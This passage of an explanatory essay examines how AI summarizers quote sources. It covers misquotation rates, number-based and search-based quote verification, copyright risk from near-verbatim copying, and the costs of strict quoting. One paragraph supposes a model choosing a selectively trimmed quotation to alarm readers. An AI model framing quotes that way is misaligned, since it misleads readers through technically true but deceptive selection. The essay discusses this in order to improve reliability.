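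All these rewards make exact copying more likely but don't guarantee it. Retyping is particularly error-prone in small models. *SEER* (2025), which tests whether models can find passages that express an emotion, measured the share of extracted passages that did not occur in the source text. When the prompt asked for the passages themselves, the share was 16.3% for Phi-4-mini and 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models prompted to highlight passages instead stayed at or below 5%. The prompt evidently can make a difference, though even a 5% error rate would be too high for a newspaper.

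A developer can avoid having the model retype quotations by letting it choose a passage that ordinary software then inserts. Zhang and colleagues, who tested how well models quote clinical guidelines, describe an existing system called LongCite, in which the model identifies supporting sentences by number. For the council leader's interview, such a system would number her two sentences. If the model returned "1", a program would copy the first sentence from the transcript, add quotation marks and take her name from the speaker label. The system could not produce version D or E, because the model would not type the quoted words.

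Quoting whole sentences also prevents version C, because the condition about the grant is in the same sentence as the closure. If the model could instead choose the first and last word of a quotation, it could still cut the condition. Neither design would make the model include her second sentence. A wrong number would retrieve a genuine remark that doesn't belong there.

The alternative is to let the model type the quotation and have a program search for it in the source afterwards. In the clinical study, 99.8% of GPT-5.4's claims came with a quote, and 98.3% still had one after the researchers discarded every quote that failed the search. Claude Opus 5's figure stayed at 98.0%. The figure fell from 74.8% to 56.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 49.6% to 36.3% for GPT-4.1 mini. Such a filter therefore removes very few quotes when the model is good, but many that readers should not see when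 it is weak.

How the program handles a failed quote matters as much as the search. Deleting the quotation marks from version D leaves "We might have to shut the library" in the summary's own voice, so a model has to rewrite the sentence as an indirect quotation. Version E would be false even as an indirect quotation. A safer program would replace the failed quote with the closest real sentence, or drop the remark if nothing close exists. It would also need to check the meaning of any paraphrase it keeps.

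Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of the papers they surveyed involved some model training, rarely with reinforcement learning, and that most relied on prompts. Prompting for exact quotes takes little effort and works nearly every time with the best current models, but a summarizer that handles thousands of interviews will still get some quotes wrong.

### Copyright pulls the other way

Developers also have a legal reason to limit exact copying. If a model reproduces copyrighted text from its training data, its operator may be liable, as in the Munich case about song lyrics.

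*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) treats nearly exact copies as posing similar copyright and privacy risks to exact ones, and measures how often models produce them. Given the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing it word for word. Counting two slightly altered continuations as well raised the chance to 35.8%. In other tests, a passage the model would never reproduce exactly had a more than 85% chance of appearing in nearly exact form.

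A near-quote is worse than either an exact quote or a real paraphrase, because it may still infringe the author's copyright and, inside quotation marks, it also misreports the speaker. A developer that blocks only exact matches could encourage near-quotes, because changing one word would get a passage through the filter. Real paraphrase and short quotations reduce the legal risk more effectively.

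Short quotations also have legal protection. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the European Union's copyright exception for quotation into conditions that a program can assess. The quotation must serve a purpose such as criticism, news reporting or research, be no longer than that purpose requires, and credit its source. The public must also have already had lawful access to the work. A sentence or two from a published interview, credited to the council leader in a news summary, should easily meet these conditions.

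Cooper and colleagues measure a risk that comes from text a model has memorized. Quoting from a transcript that a user pastes in, such as one of their council's meeting, raises few of the same concerns. That user also has the greatest need for exact words, so a blanket preference for paraphrase would serve them badly. A developer could instead allow longer quotations from text the user supplies and restrict quotations from memory, which are also less reliable.

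Developers' published rules for their models also bear on selective quotation. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding is a form of lying. A model that chose version C to alarm readers would break both rules. But both are aimed at intentional deception, so they less clearly cover a summarizer that drops the condition by accident.

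### What strict quoting costs

Summaries made only of copied sentences read badly. Long and colleagues compared two ways of prompting a model to copy. One allowed it only to select and reorder sentences from the source, while the other let it revise an answer repeatedly as long as much of the wording stayed the same. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. For DeepSeek-V3, the strict method had a perplexity of 40.3 and the looser one 26.1. The looser method's average faithfulness score was only about two points lower (88.9 against 91.0), so the extra strictness does not seem worthwhile for most of a summary.

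Readers may also find copied text less useful. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research on AI search engines in which the engines with more precise citations copied more and were rated less useful. Those engines may have differed in other ways, so copying did not necessarily cause the lower ratings.

A strict filter also leaves fewer quotes, and it probably removes more from some speakers than from others. Models tend to tidy speech, so they are more likely to alter the words of someone who hesitates, restarts sentences or speaks a regional dialect. If the filter then removes every altered quote, the summary will quote practised speakers directly and paraphrase everyone else. Reporters have long created a similar disparity by cleaning up some people's quotes and not others'. Software that inserts the original words avoids this disparity, though some speakers might prefer the paraphrase.

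The most serious drawback is false assurance, because a reader who learns that a program has verified every quotation may stop checking whether the quotations mean what the summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that people treat the mere presence of citations as proof. In their tests, 40 of the claims beside Claude Opus 5's genuine quotes overstated the strength of the guideline, for example by turning "should" into "must". Another nine extended a recommendation to more people than it covered. A green tick next to version C would be accurate, but it would make readers less likely to suspect the missing condition.

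It would be more careful to label the words only as matching the transcript. Better instructions also help. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that their quotes had to support every point of a claim, most improved and copied just as accurately as before, though many claims still went further than the quotes beside them.
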